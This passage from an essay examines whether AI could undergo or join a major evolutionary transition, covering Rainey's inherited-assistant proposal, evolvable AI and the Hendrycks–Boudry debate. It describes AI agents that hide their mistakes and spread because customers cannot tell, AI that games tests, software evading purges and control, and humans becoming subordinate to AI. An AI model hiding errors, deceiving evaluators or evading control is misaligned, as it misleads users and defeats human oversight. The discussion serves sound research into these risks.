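AI systems also divide work among themselves. One copy of a model can write a program while another checks it for mistakes, much as genetically identical cells become skin or liver, though the copies can swap roles on the next job. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) discusses a recent paper, co-written by Szathmáry, that lists teams of AI agents among several trends resembling a major transition, because such teams make it less clear what counts as a single AI. The article also notes that similar trends happen on a smaller scale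 in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

Reproductive division of labour matters most. McShea explains why using a model by the palaeobiologist Carl Simpson. If one in every hundred members of a colony is defective, a new colony founded by a hundred randomly chosen members has a 63 percent chance of starting with at least one defective member. With a single founder, the chance is 1 percent. Colonies can therefore do better by leaving reproduction to a few dedicated members, which frees the others to specialise. Coral colonies have no dedicated reproducers and almost no division of labour, while colonies of bryozoans (tiny filter-feeding animals) have dedicated reproducers and divide their labour. Simpson found this pattern across thousands of colonial or social species.

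A family of AI models has a slightly similar arrangement. The developer keeps a master copy of the weights and makes working copies to serve customers. The working copies usually leave no descendants, since new versions start from the master. Simpson's reason for such an arrangement hardly applies to software, however, because digital copies are rarely defective. Experience can also pass from working copies to the next version if the developer trains it on records of their conversations, whereas skin cells have no comparable way to influence the next generation.

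The table applies the three features to the four candidates.

| Candidate | New way of transmitting information | Loss of independent replication | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of digital data | Partly: code acts without a reader, but most files are older kinds of message | No: files never replicated independently | Hardly any: most files don't work together as parts of a whole |
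| Family of AI models | Yes, if a transition can be purely informational: copies carry skills that nobody has written down | No: models have needed people and machines from the start | Partly: master and working copies differ, but most roles are reversible |
| Human society with its networks | Partly: people gain new tools, but language was already unlimited | No: people depend on networks but can have children without them | Partly: there are many specialists, but most can change jobs |
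| Firm run largely by AI | Partly: its owners could copy much of its know-how as files | No: its staff reproduce elsewhere, and its AI may also serve rivals | Yes, but both people and AI can change roles |

The third row does not settle whether human society was already an individual, or partway to becoming one, before it had digital networks, a question biologists have debated for decades. If it was, those networks might be completing an old transition.

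### Whether human society ever made a transition

According to *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, a group becomes a higher-level organism when selection between groups outweighs selection within them, and human evolution was probably an example of this.

Powers and colleagues say that human societies "largely meet the criteria" for a major transition. They attribute the change to institutions, which let people negotiate the rules they will live under. Suppose a merchant earns 3 coins from an honest deal and 5 from cheating, but nobody who hears that he cheated will trade with him again. If he expects one more deal after this one, he earns 6 coins by being honest in both and only 5 by cheating now. This deters him only if other merchants would hear about the cheating. In medieval Europe, merchants could pay to register a complaint with a judge and to check for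 complaints against a trading partner. A cheat who wanted to go on trading therefore had good reason to pay any fine the judge imposed, even though the judge couldn't force him to.

Seller ratings on websites serve much the same purpose today, among far more strangers. In both cases each trader benefits directly from behaving well, so the system works even if traders are unrelated and make no sacrifices for the group. This explains well how large societies hold together, but it also shows that they can do so without becoming units that reproduce.

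Stearns (2007), in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, asked whether humans had begun a transition from individual to group and then stopped. McShea quotes his suggestion that the transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy". Waring and Wood supply the reasoning, which is that migration makes groups genetically more alike, trade makes them depend on one another, and both weaken selection between groups.

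Waring and Wood answer that Stearns was looking at the wrong kind of inheritance. Their argument runs as follows:

- People wait two or three decades to pass on their genes, but they can pass on an idea within seconds of learning it, so culture can adapt faster.
- Culture often solves a problem before genes have time to, as surgery does for difficult births, and an increasing share of useful inherited information is therefore cultural.
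- Groups hold much of that information, in the form of farming, defence, schools and medicine.
- The main unit of adaptation is therefore moving from the genetic individual to the cultural group.

If they are right, migration needn't stop the transition, because two populations can mix genetically while their members still belong to competing cultures. They call the transition "ongoing and accelerating".

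The last step is the weakest. People plausibly survive mainly because of what their societies know, and increasingly so, but it doesn't follow that societies reproduce. Waring and Wood also allow cultural groups to overlap, as corporations and nations do, and say that membership needn't be permanent or exclusive. A person could then belong to many higher-level individuals at once, unlike a liver cell, which belongs to one organism.

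McShea's first reason for scepticism is about this overlap. Selection can act on a society only if the society is distinct, with more and stronger connections inside it than across its edges. He compares human groups to a box of chocolates that have started to melt together. People belong to families, clubs, workplaces and religions whose boundaries cut across one another. Computer networks probably make this worse by making it easy to form ties with people elsewhere. Carmel tentatively suggests that the whole global network is becoming a single unit, which would remove the problem of boundaries. But a single global unit, like the noosphere, would have no rivals or offspring for selection to act on.

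His second reason is that selection can favor things that last, grow or leave many offspring, and only the third kind of selection builds complex adaptations. It can do so because it tries out many variants at the same time. A microbe that survives for ages inside a protective cyst succeeds by lasting, and a clone of aspens that spreads over a hillside succeeds by growing. Most human societies probably leave no daughter societies, so they seem to evolve mainly by lasting or growing.

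One of the remaining two reasons is that human specialisation is largely reversible. A firefighter can become a pianist, for example. The other is that reproduction is so widely shared that almost any small random group could found a new society. McShea also expects members of a true higher-level individual to lose parts they no longer need, as mitochondria lost many of their genes and the sieve cells that carry sap in plants lost nearly everything inside them. Human brains may have shrunk over the last few thousand years, but people have lost nothing on that scale and could still survive alone in the wild.

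McShea admits that these judgments are impressionistic, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out a human transition. Societies might have become individuals by a different route, and he leaves open whether biologists should then use the same name for it.

Nejad Kourki considers the second reason decisive, because something can be a unit of selection only if it reproduces. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly points out that a tree isn't fitter just because it has more cells. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod tried to avoid this problem by treating linked traditions, rather than societies, as the individuals. Hunting large game, for example, involves traditions of making tools and processing meat, and each makes sense only alongside the others. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. This seems right, so there is no clear case that human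 society has undergone a transition in individuality. Nejad Kourki still allows that societies may have gone through major transitions in a looser sense.

Of McShea's objections, AI could probably do most to weaken the one about reproduction. A firm today can open a new branch, but it can't copy its employees, and a franchise manual records only some of what they know. If nearly all of a firm's know-how were in software, its owner could set up fifty slightly different copies, close those that lost money and copy those that did well. Selection would then act on firms through reproduction. But the copies would compete for the same customers, and most owners would probably prefer to keep one firm and try out the variations inside it. The firm would then be growing, as the aspens do, rather than reproducing.

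## Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Human societies are poor candidates for a new evolutionary individual, mainly because most leave no daughter societies. Rainey agrees, and compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in parts of Britain. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried his 2023 paper, discusses his proposal for a future transition alongside one that places the human transition more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with their own cultures. Rainey thinks a person paired with an AI system is a better candidate than a society, because an outside rule could make the two reproduce together. He calls such outside help ecological scaffolding.

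### Reeds in a pond

Natural selection can improve how groups reproduce, but only if groups already vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups. Selection among groups therefore can't explain how groups came to have these properties. Rainey (2023), writing for general readers in the magazine *Max Planck Research*, compares the problem to the chicken and the egg. He proposes that the surroundings can supply the missing properties.

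His example is a pond full of single-celled microbes that need oxygen. They use up most of the oxygen in the water, so cells grow much better at the surface, but they can stay there only by clinging to something. A few reeds stick up out of the pond. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and collapses. A cell from a mat on another reed then reaches the bare reed and starts a new mat.

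The cells have no inborn ability to form a larger organism, but the mats can now evolve by natural selection. The gaps between reeds keep the mats apart, so they can differ. A mat that seeds an empty reed has in effect reproduced, and the new mat resembles the old one because it grew from one of its cells. Within a mat, the fastest-dividing cells do best. But if their mat collapses early, it has little time to seed other reeds. Slower cells that put resources into the glue holding a mat together may therefore leave more descendants in the end.

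If this goes on long enough, the mats may evolve their own way of doing what the reeds did for them, such as a life cycle that alternates between cells that build the mat and cells that travel. Rainey reports that bacteria have evolved such cycles in laboratory experiments. Until the mats can do without the reeds, they are units of selection only while the reeds stand.

### Red and green bacteria

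The cells in a mat are relatives, whereas a human and an AI system would be unlike partners. Rainey's 2023 paper therefore includes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one glow green and the other red. Rogers and McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample in a fresh well, so each chosen community left two offspring. The experiment ran for 35 of these cycles.

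When the researchers chose communities at random, the green cells took over every well because they grew faster. When they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mix, both colours survived because selection among communities had overcome selection among cells.

The process worked partly because sampling is imprecise. A random sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well usually contains between 40 and 60 green ones, so some offspring started out greener than others and the researchers could keep the yellowest.

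The experiment shows that outside selection, applied by two researchers every other day for ten weeks, can hold two partners together. Rainey predicts that the partners would then evolve to stay together without this scaffold. He imagines that at first only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent. If a mutant red cell interacted with green cells in a way that raised this to half, its community would soon replace the others. Some mathematical models support his prediction, because in them the partners evolve interactions that keep the mixture steady even after the scaffold is gone.

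### A law about inheriting AI

Rainey proposes a law as the scaffold for humans and AI. It would require everyone to have a personal AI device and, when they have children, to copy what it has learned to the children's devices. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The AI systems would vary too, since each adjusts to its user, and the law would make them reproduce whenever their users do.

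Suppose one mother's AI assistant has become good at arranging childcare around her shifts, and she has three children. Another mother's assistant has become good at keeping her up late playing games, and she has one child. If each child receives a copy of their mother's assistant, the childcare kind goes from half of the assistants to three-quarters in one generation. Selection has then acted on each mother and her assistant as a pair, even though the assistant isn't passed on through egg or sperm.

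The phone and its operating system can change freely, because only the learned part needs to pass from parent to child. Some of this already happens when parents hand down an old phone with its apps and subscriptions. At first the AI would depend completely on people, who would not depend on it. Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual, until the law is no longer necessary. He also thinks the partners might become physically connected, since closer contact would make inheritance more reliable.

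Rainey considers whether the copy should come from one parent or both. By analogy with mitochondria, one seems better, because two sets would probably compete inside the child and harm it. He is more worried about who controls the contents. A government or a religious group could fill the devices with algorithms that serve its own goals, and he adds that powerful AI systems might impose the rule themselves.

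Rainey thinks a similar law for groups of people wouldn't work. A government could assign people to groups, forbid them to marry outside their group, and split the groups that did well so that groups reproduced. But each person would gain by breaking costly rules, and the arrangement would collapse without constant policing. A personal AI system would gain less by defecting under his law, because it leaves copies only if its user has children.

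Even so, Rainey's law would produce a unit of selection before it produced an individual, because people could still have children without AI when the law took effect.

### One AI for the whole world

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, made a related argument in an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints its opening. The article describes an AI system that spreads through the world's institutions and acts as a unit. The system does not reproduce, but it probably modifies its own code in response to feedback. Economic competition could help produce such a system without anyone designing all of it.

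Humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a division of labour in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. It also lists three mechanisms that Rainey and Hochberg think are already visible: AI influences whom people marry and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide things.

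All three are evidence of growing dependence, but none is a form of reproduction. A single worldwide AI also makes selection on human–AI pairs harder to imagine. If everyone has the same AI partner, the pairs differ only in their human half, so selection among them is just selection among people. Bownds suggests that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI, which would restore some variation, though cultures rarely have offspring either.

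### Three routes

Rainey's next paper concedes much of this. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* distinguishes three routes by what reproduces. In the first route, AI persists without reproducing, as large language models do now. Developers retrain them, and each version keeps improvements from the last, which makes the process more Lamarckian than Darwinian. Such systems could change which people do well and so alter human evolution, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI architecture. Even then, only the humans would reproduce. Rainey and Hochberg's worldwide AI follows this route, so by Rainey's later standard it could create the conditions for a transition without completing one.

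The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. Humans could form partnerships with them, much as two microbes once did. But a lineage with its own offspring can also gain at its partner's expense, so a stable partnership would need ways to police this. In the third route, the inherited assistant, the AI need not reproduce by itself. A reliable rule passes it from parents to children, so the human and the AI have offspring as a pair from the beginning.

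Human–AI composites can vary, reproduce and inherit as composites only on the second and third routes. Rainey calls the third the clearest candidate for an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage makes its own future partner instead of acquiring one from outside.

### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Most things a lineage produces never become lineages themselves. Duplicated genes stay in the genome, and tools and language still depend on people. Rainey's main exception is transmissible cancer. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some marine bivalves, tumour cells pass from one animal to another and keep dividing. The tumour cells in an infected dog descend from a different dog, the one in which the cancer first arose. They accumulate mutations and undergo selection, so they are a Darwinian population in their own right.

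These cancers remain parasites, but an internal lineage can also end up serving the whole. In experiments with microbes, mutants that exploited simple groups of cells could, under the right conditions, become the cells that gave rise to new groups, somewhat like eggs or sperm.

The cancers show that a new lineage can start within an old one. They are much weaker evidence that a tool can become a lineage, because a tumour cell inherits working machinery for division from the animal it came from, while an AI model inherits no such machinery from its programmers. Computer viruses are a closer match, but they have stayed parasites too.

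### Firms with offspring

The same paper suggests that businesses could bring about a human–AI individual. An AI-run firm could have offspring, as in the example of the fifty copies, and Rainey adds that the copied systems could recruit new staff elsewhere. He expects such firms to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

Schönfeldt proposes that members would benefit from belonging to such a firm, and that selection among firms would make the members more dependent on one another. The proposal appears in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short conference abstract with preliminary results.

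This version avoids one difficulty with family assistants, since a firm could produce offspring in months instead of decades. But the new firm recruits its workers from the labour market, much as a newly hatched bobtail squid picks up its luminous bacteria from seawater, so they are not descendants of the old firm's workers. An AI agent in a successful firm leaves more copies, while a human employee may get only a higher salary, not more children. The more likely result is an evolving line of AI-run organisations for which workers are part of the environment. That could harm the workers without making them part of a new organism.

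### The nucleus and the mitochondrion

Rainey draws his most serious warning from the union of an archaeon and a bacterium that produced the complex cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he traces the nucleus, which controls the cell, to the archaeon. The bacterium, now the mitochondrion, lost most of its genome and came under the control of the nucleus.

He concludes that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up controlling the composite individual that results. Once selection acts on the composite, it favours whatever arrangement works best for the whole, and the fact that humans built the AI makes no difference. If AI is better placed to handle information and coordinate reproduction, humans could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria in a cell.

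Co-authors Hochberg and Rainey view this prospect differently. In the institute's press release, Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms. Rainey thinks people today would be horrified, although a visiting alien might merely marvel, and the merged partners would have little awareness of ever having been separate. Hochberg's point about stability applies to the wholes and is less reassuring for the parts, since selection on a whole can favour traits that harm them.

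The analogy supports the claim that being first, or being the maker, offers no protection, but it doesn't show which partner would be the nucleus. In Rainey's thought experiment the AI looks more like the mitochondrion, because it reproduces only when its host does, and he models its inheritance on that of mitochondria. Control over copying may be a better guide to which role each partner would have. If parents decide what their children's assistants inherit, people keep some control over the partnership that they would lose if the AI, or the company selling it, decided instead.

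### Hammers and updates

Rainey considers the objection that people have always had tools, using hammers as his example. A good hammer can affect its owner's survival, its design improves with use, and parents can leave it to their children. He accepts that scaffolding could in principle apply to people and objects in general. But he replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so humans and AI could become dependent on each other much faster than humans and hammers.

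That difference is real, but it can weaken his argument. An assistant that learns quickly from a child will soon have adapted to the child, and may keep little of what it learned from the parents. A hammer passed down in a family changes far less. Farmland is an even harder case for him. Children inherit it, and for much of history it affected how many of them survived, but nobody thinks a farmer and a field are one organism. Rainey would class most such things as parts of the environment and inherited AI as part of human development. That distinction depends on how far the human comes to need the AI, which his law leaves to later evolution.

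Updates are a bigger problem. Rainey says human gut microbes and their host would evolve as a unit if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and no others colonized the gut later. Commercial AI is far from meeting that condition, because a vendor can send every customer the same new model overnight. If updates and changes of provider overwrote a tenth of an assistant's remaining inherited traits each year, only about 7 percent would be left after 25 years (0.9 to the 25th power), when its user might be having children. What the assistant had learned could survive as a file of memories and preferences, as Rainey proposes, but a new model might act on the same file quite differently.

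*Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, a study of partnerships between microbes, describes a similar condition. Selection may favour a pair over its free-living members when the partners are inherited together more often than by chance. When every family receives the same AI from the same company, a person's parentage has almost no bearing on which AI they will have.

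Under Rainey's law, an assistant that left its user too distracted to have children would disappear with the user. In a market, the same assistant could spread to millions of other people, because its vendor has an incentive to sell it as long as they keep paying. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a lonely or over-attached person relies on a constantly encouraging chatbot and their exchanges amplify the person's errors. People and AI can therefore become tightly coupled without sharing an interest in reproduction.

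### Generations and measurements

Rogers and McConnell's 35 cycles of selection took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 27 years each would take more than 900 years. The researchers also discarded half of the communities in every cycle, which is stronger selection than differences between AI assistants are likely to cause. AI designs change completely within a small fraction of one human generation, so selection on human–AI families would act on combinations that had long since gone out of use.

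Rainey has become more cautious about the prospect of a human–AI transition. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that his latest paper sets out the conditions for recognising one but does not predict that it will happen.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a published response to the 2025 article, argues that a human–AI composite could be a single unit of selection without having a single mind, as many biological collectives are. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a removable tool to sharing with it a lasting, jointly revised memory of events. Most current uses belong near the bottom, and Shi regards the top level as "not established". A navigation app, for example, can be indispensable to a driver and still be outside the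 driver's mind. Separating the unit of selection from the mind leaves Rainey and Hochberg's evolutionary argument intact, but it also means that evidence that people think closely with AI would not be evidence that they reproduce with it.

*Cognition spaces* sets a stricter standard for the evolution itself. It compares how people and AI now adapt to each other with Lamarckian evolution, and suggests that this could become Darwinian coevolution if AI gained real agency and evolved by itself. That is close to Rainey's second route. His third route requires less, since a rule about copying could make even a passive assistant part of a lineage.

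Neither of Rainey's papers measures how AI affects the number of children people have, though he asserts that phones and apps already affect fitness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the two populations evolving together, doesn't measure this either, because it assumes the effect of AI on human reproduction. To measure it, researchers would have to follow families for decades and find that differences between parents' assistants reappear in their children's, and that these differences predict the number of grandchildren after controlling for factors such as income and education. Almost no families could be studied this way today, because hardly any child has an assistant that learned its habits from a parent.

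## AI systems as a population that evolves by natural selection

Rainey's second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) that current research may soon produce such systems. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and suggest it could amount to a "Life 2.0".

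Under this definition, the thing that evolves could be a whole model, a prompt (the written instructions a model receives), a piece of code that a model runs, or the procedure by which a model learns. In each case the versions must form a Darwinian population, as bacteria do. For AI, reproductive success could mean that people reuse, adapt or install one version more often than others, according to The Brighter Side of News' summary of the article, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

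The breeder scenario, in which people choose what gets copied, already exists for prompts. Promptbreeder starts with a set of prompts, has a language model rewrite them, tests the results and keeps the best for the next round. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic arithmetic and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. In an ecosystem scenario, where nobody sets the test, Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception to arise, because they have arisen even in very simple systems.

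### Where the differences come from

Natural selection requires variation, and digital copying produces almost none. A 140-gigabyte AI model contains about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. At the lowest error rate in Gillings and colleagues' table, about one copy in 90,000 would contain a wrong bit, which would probably make no difference. Bacteria get new variants from copying errors, but AI models need another source of them.

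New variants of AI models most often come from further training. A developer trains a finished model on legal documents, for example, and the new version behaves differently but keeps nearly all of the old one's abilities. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in an adapter, a small additional file that other people can copy and attach to their own model. Developers can also create a model with two parents by merging two related models, for instance by averaging their weights.

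An AI agent, meaning a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, also depends on ordinary code that gives it tools and a memory, and programs can edit that code. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes a system that does this, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. If the new agent works and does something interesting, it can become a parent too. Since the agents are themselves programs for writing code, better ones can be better at producing offspring.

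Agents can also pass on what they learn, which makes their evolution partly Lamarckian. If an agent finds a quicker way to search a database and saves it in a memory file, every later copy that gets the file starts with that method. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

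Finally, agents can borrow public code. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other bacteria, and to cancer reusing growth programs already in the body's genome. An AI lineage would not need to wait for a lucky mutation if it could find the function it lacked and add it, which is one reason to expect software to evolve quickly.

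In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that if AI companies constantly take ideas from one another, the lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". They add that engineers often replace a design wholesale, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. The point about borrowing has some force, because a model that takes its best features from its competitors has no distinct lineage for selection to favour. But bacteria swap genes all the time and still evolve antibiotic resistance. Where borrowing is common, selection may act less on whole models than on the individual adapters or pieces of code that spread between them.

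### Tierra and Avida

Müller and colleagues expect parasites partly because of experiments with programs that copy themselves. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. He placed a program of 80 instructions in the memory of a simulated computer, where it could do nothing except copy itself into free memory. Copies took turns using the processor, random changes altered some of their instructions, and when memory filled up the system deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest. Ray set no goal beyond copying, but programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

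Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead, so they took less computation to reproduce. These parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which took over the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them. According to The Brighter Side of News, cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them.

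Tierra shows that parasitism needs neither intelligence nor an intention to cheat. It is weaker evidence about how an AI population would begin, because Ray wrote Tierra's first program to copy itself and designed the instructions so that a randomly changed program would often still work. Today's AI models start with neither advantage, although their ability to write code may partly make up for this.

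Avida, a later system, keeps each program in its own protected memory, so a program can't simply run its neighbour's code. Programs do better if they perform logic tasks chosen by the researchers, such as comparing two numbers bit by bit. In one study the experimenters added parasites, which took processor time from the hosts they infected. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one task. A host could therefore escape by switching to a task the parasites did not perform, usually a harder one, until parasites evolved to perform it too. Hosts evolving alongside parasites repeatedly developed more complex functions.

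The Avida result is relevant to attempts to control evolving software, because an attacker that kept adapting made its targets more complex. But both systems ran on a computer that people could switch off, and neither could affect anything outside it. Boudry notes that these worlds were open only in the sense that nobody intervened in the selection.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already argued that ordinary economic competition is enough to subject AI systems to natural selection. He reasons that because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. His example is the lancet liver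 fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host.

To show that AI would evolve, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He thinks AI meets all three easily. The second does not even require copying, because a model trained from scratch still resembles its predecessors if the developer reuses their data and design. He supports this with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

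Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of offspring that individual leaves, and z̄ and w̄ are the population averages of z and w. The first term measures selection, the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures how much offspring differ from their parents.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI agents hide their mistakes. Customers can't tell, so these agents look more reliable, and customers order three copies of each of them but only two of each honest agent. The next generation contains 60 agents that hide mistakes and 160 that do not, so the share that hide mistakes has risen from 20 to 27 percent. This increase is the first term, and it happened although nobody wanted it. Now suppose the developer retrains the new copies and half of the 60 stop hiding mistakes. The share falls to 14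 percent, even though selection still favoured hiding, and this reduction is the second term. To keep the share from rising above 20 percent, the developer would have to correct about 27 percent of the copies that hide mistakes in each generation.

Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm such corrections. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has all the options of the first and a few more. It will therefore sometimes make more money, and rival firms will copy it. He also expects firms to stop checking their agents' work after months without an error, because checking costs money. Eventually, in his view, AI systems will design their successors, and humans will lose their influence over the second term as well.

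This argument is plausible in places, but it assumes that the extra options are worth having. A firm whose agent breaks the law may be sued or lose customers, and competitors will then copy the law-abiding agent instead. The Price equation holds in both cases, so it does not predict which will happen.

### Selection by people who look ahead

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses one meaning of natural selection in his premise and another in his conclusion. Lewontin's definition covers both dog breeding and the evolution of wolves, but the generalisation that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing.

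Boudry and Friederich explain the difference with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He rates populations on several dimensions, such as how faithfully they copy, how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether small changes tend to have small effects. Populations that score well on all of them are paradigm cases, and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses marginal because they spread without producing new variants. Human societies are marginal because they grow without clearly reproducing. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process.

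| | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Commercial AI models | AI systems copying themselves without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutations and borrowed genes | Mostly deliberate changes by developers, with some trial and error | Changes the systems make or pick up |
| Lines of descent | Mostly branching, with some exchange | Heavily tangled | Would depend on how much they borrow |
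| What decides which are copied | Survival and growth | Developers, customers and regulators | Success at spreading |
| Place on the scale | Close to fully Darwinian | Weakly Darwinian | Possibly close to fully Darwinian |

On this account AI is domesticated, meaning that humans control its reproduction. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, as some people have bred dogs to fight, but the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

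A market has no single breeder, so it might produce something that none of its members wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures it exposed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works inside. On the lack of understanding, they reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

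Their own example shows the limits of that reply, because deliberate selection can still produce unwanted traits. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene, and they found out only because people became ill soon after eating them. A fault in an AI system may take much longer to show.

The hardest case for Boudry and Friederich is an AI system that behaves well because it understands the test. They object that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. They also think designers would notice if selfishness built up over many generations. The first objection works against scenarios in which an AI system schemes, but less well against the agents that hide mistakes, which spread without any motive because customers couldn't see the difference. Hendrycks lists "appearing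 useful" among the traits that could spread in this way.

### Selection for escape

Müller and colleagues reply that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers have selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

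Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He argues that more ability does not bring a desire to dominate. He is probably right about the desire, but a chess program can only choose moves, and its supervisor can turn it off without knowing any chess. An agent that writes software and uses other computers can get around a restriction in the course of an ordinary task, so greater ability can make it harder to control even if it has no desire to be free.

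The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them. Müller and colleagues point out that websites may then favour versions that keep people clicking, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters, whatever the original developer intended. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry calls it farming with many farmers, some of them malicious. He adds that dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. That seems right about the average system, but variety offers less protection against a single harmful type, which could spread even if the other types were harmless.

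Müller and colleagues' strongest argument concerns what happens if control fails. Removing most but not all of an evolving population selects for the ability to survive removal. Suppose a million copies of a program are running where they shouldn't, and 100 of them carry a change that gives them a 50 percent chance of surviving a purge. The purge removes 99.9 percent of the others, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 altered ones. If the survivors multiply back to a million, about 5 percent will carry the change. After a second identical purge, about 96 percent of the survivors will carry it. Once those survivors multiply, a third purge will remove only about half of the population.

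Boudry accepts this argument. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he notes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe, because programmers have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The parasite comparison is reassuring only while AI depends on human industry as a parasite depends on its host. Müller and colleagues point to a different precedent, cyanobacteria, whose oxygen made much of the Earth hostile to existing microbes. The cyanobacteria did not depend on those microbes, so harming them did not limit the cyanobacteria's own growth.

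Müller and colleagues want humans to have centralised, "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. People have already published the weights of many capable models, so control over those is neither centralised nor complete. The demand makes more sense when applied to the next step, letting AI systems start and run their own copies without anyone's approval.

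### Danger without human-level intelligence

Most discussion of AI risk concerns systems that match or exceed people at nearly everything. Müller and colleagues call that threshold arbitrary. They think a more important one may be the level of complexity at which evolvable AI can keep evolving greater complexity. Their example of a simple danger is the rabies virus, which has no mind but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, particularly if many of them cooperated as ants do.

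Rabies shows that a manipulator can be much simpler than its victim, but not that manipulation is easy to evolve, since the virus descends from a long line of viruses that had to get from one animal to another. Boudry makes the same objection to another comparison by Müller and colleagues, who warn of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. The virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have domesticated AI throughout its history.

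But an AI lineage would not have to evolve everything from scratch. A language model can already write programs and hold a persuasive conversation, because it learned from text and code that people wrote. Selection would only need to favour versions that used those abilities in ways that led to more copies.

### How close it is

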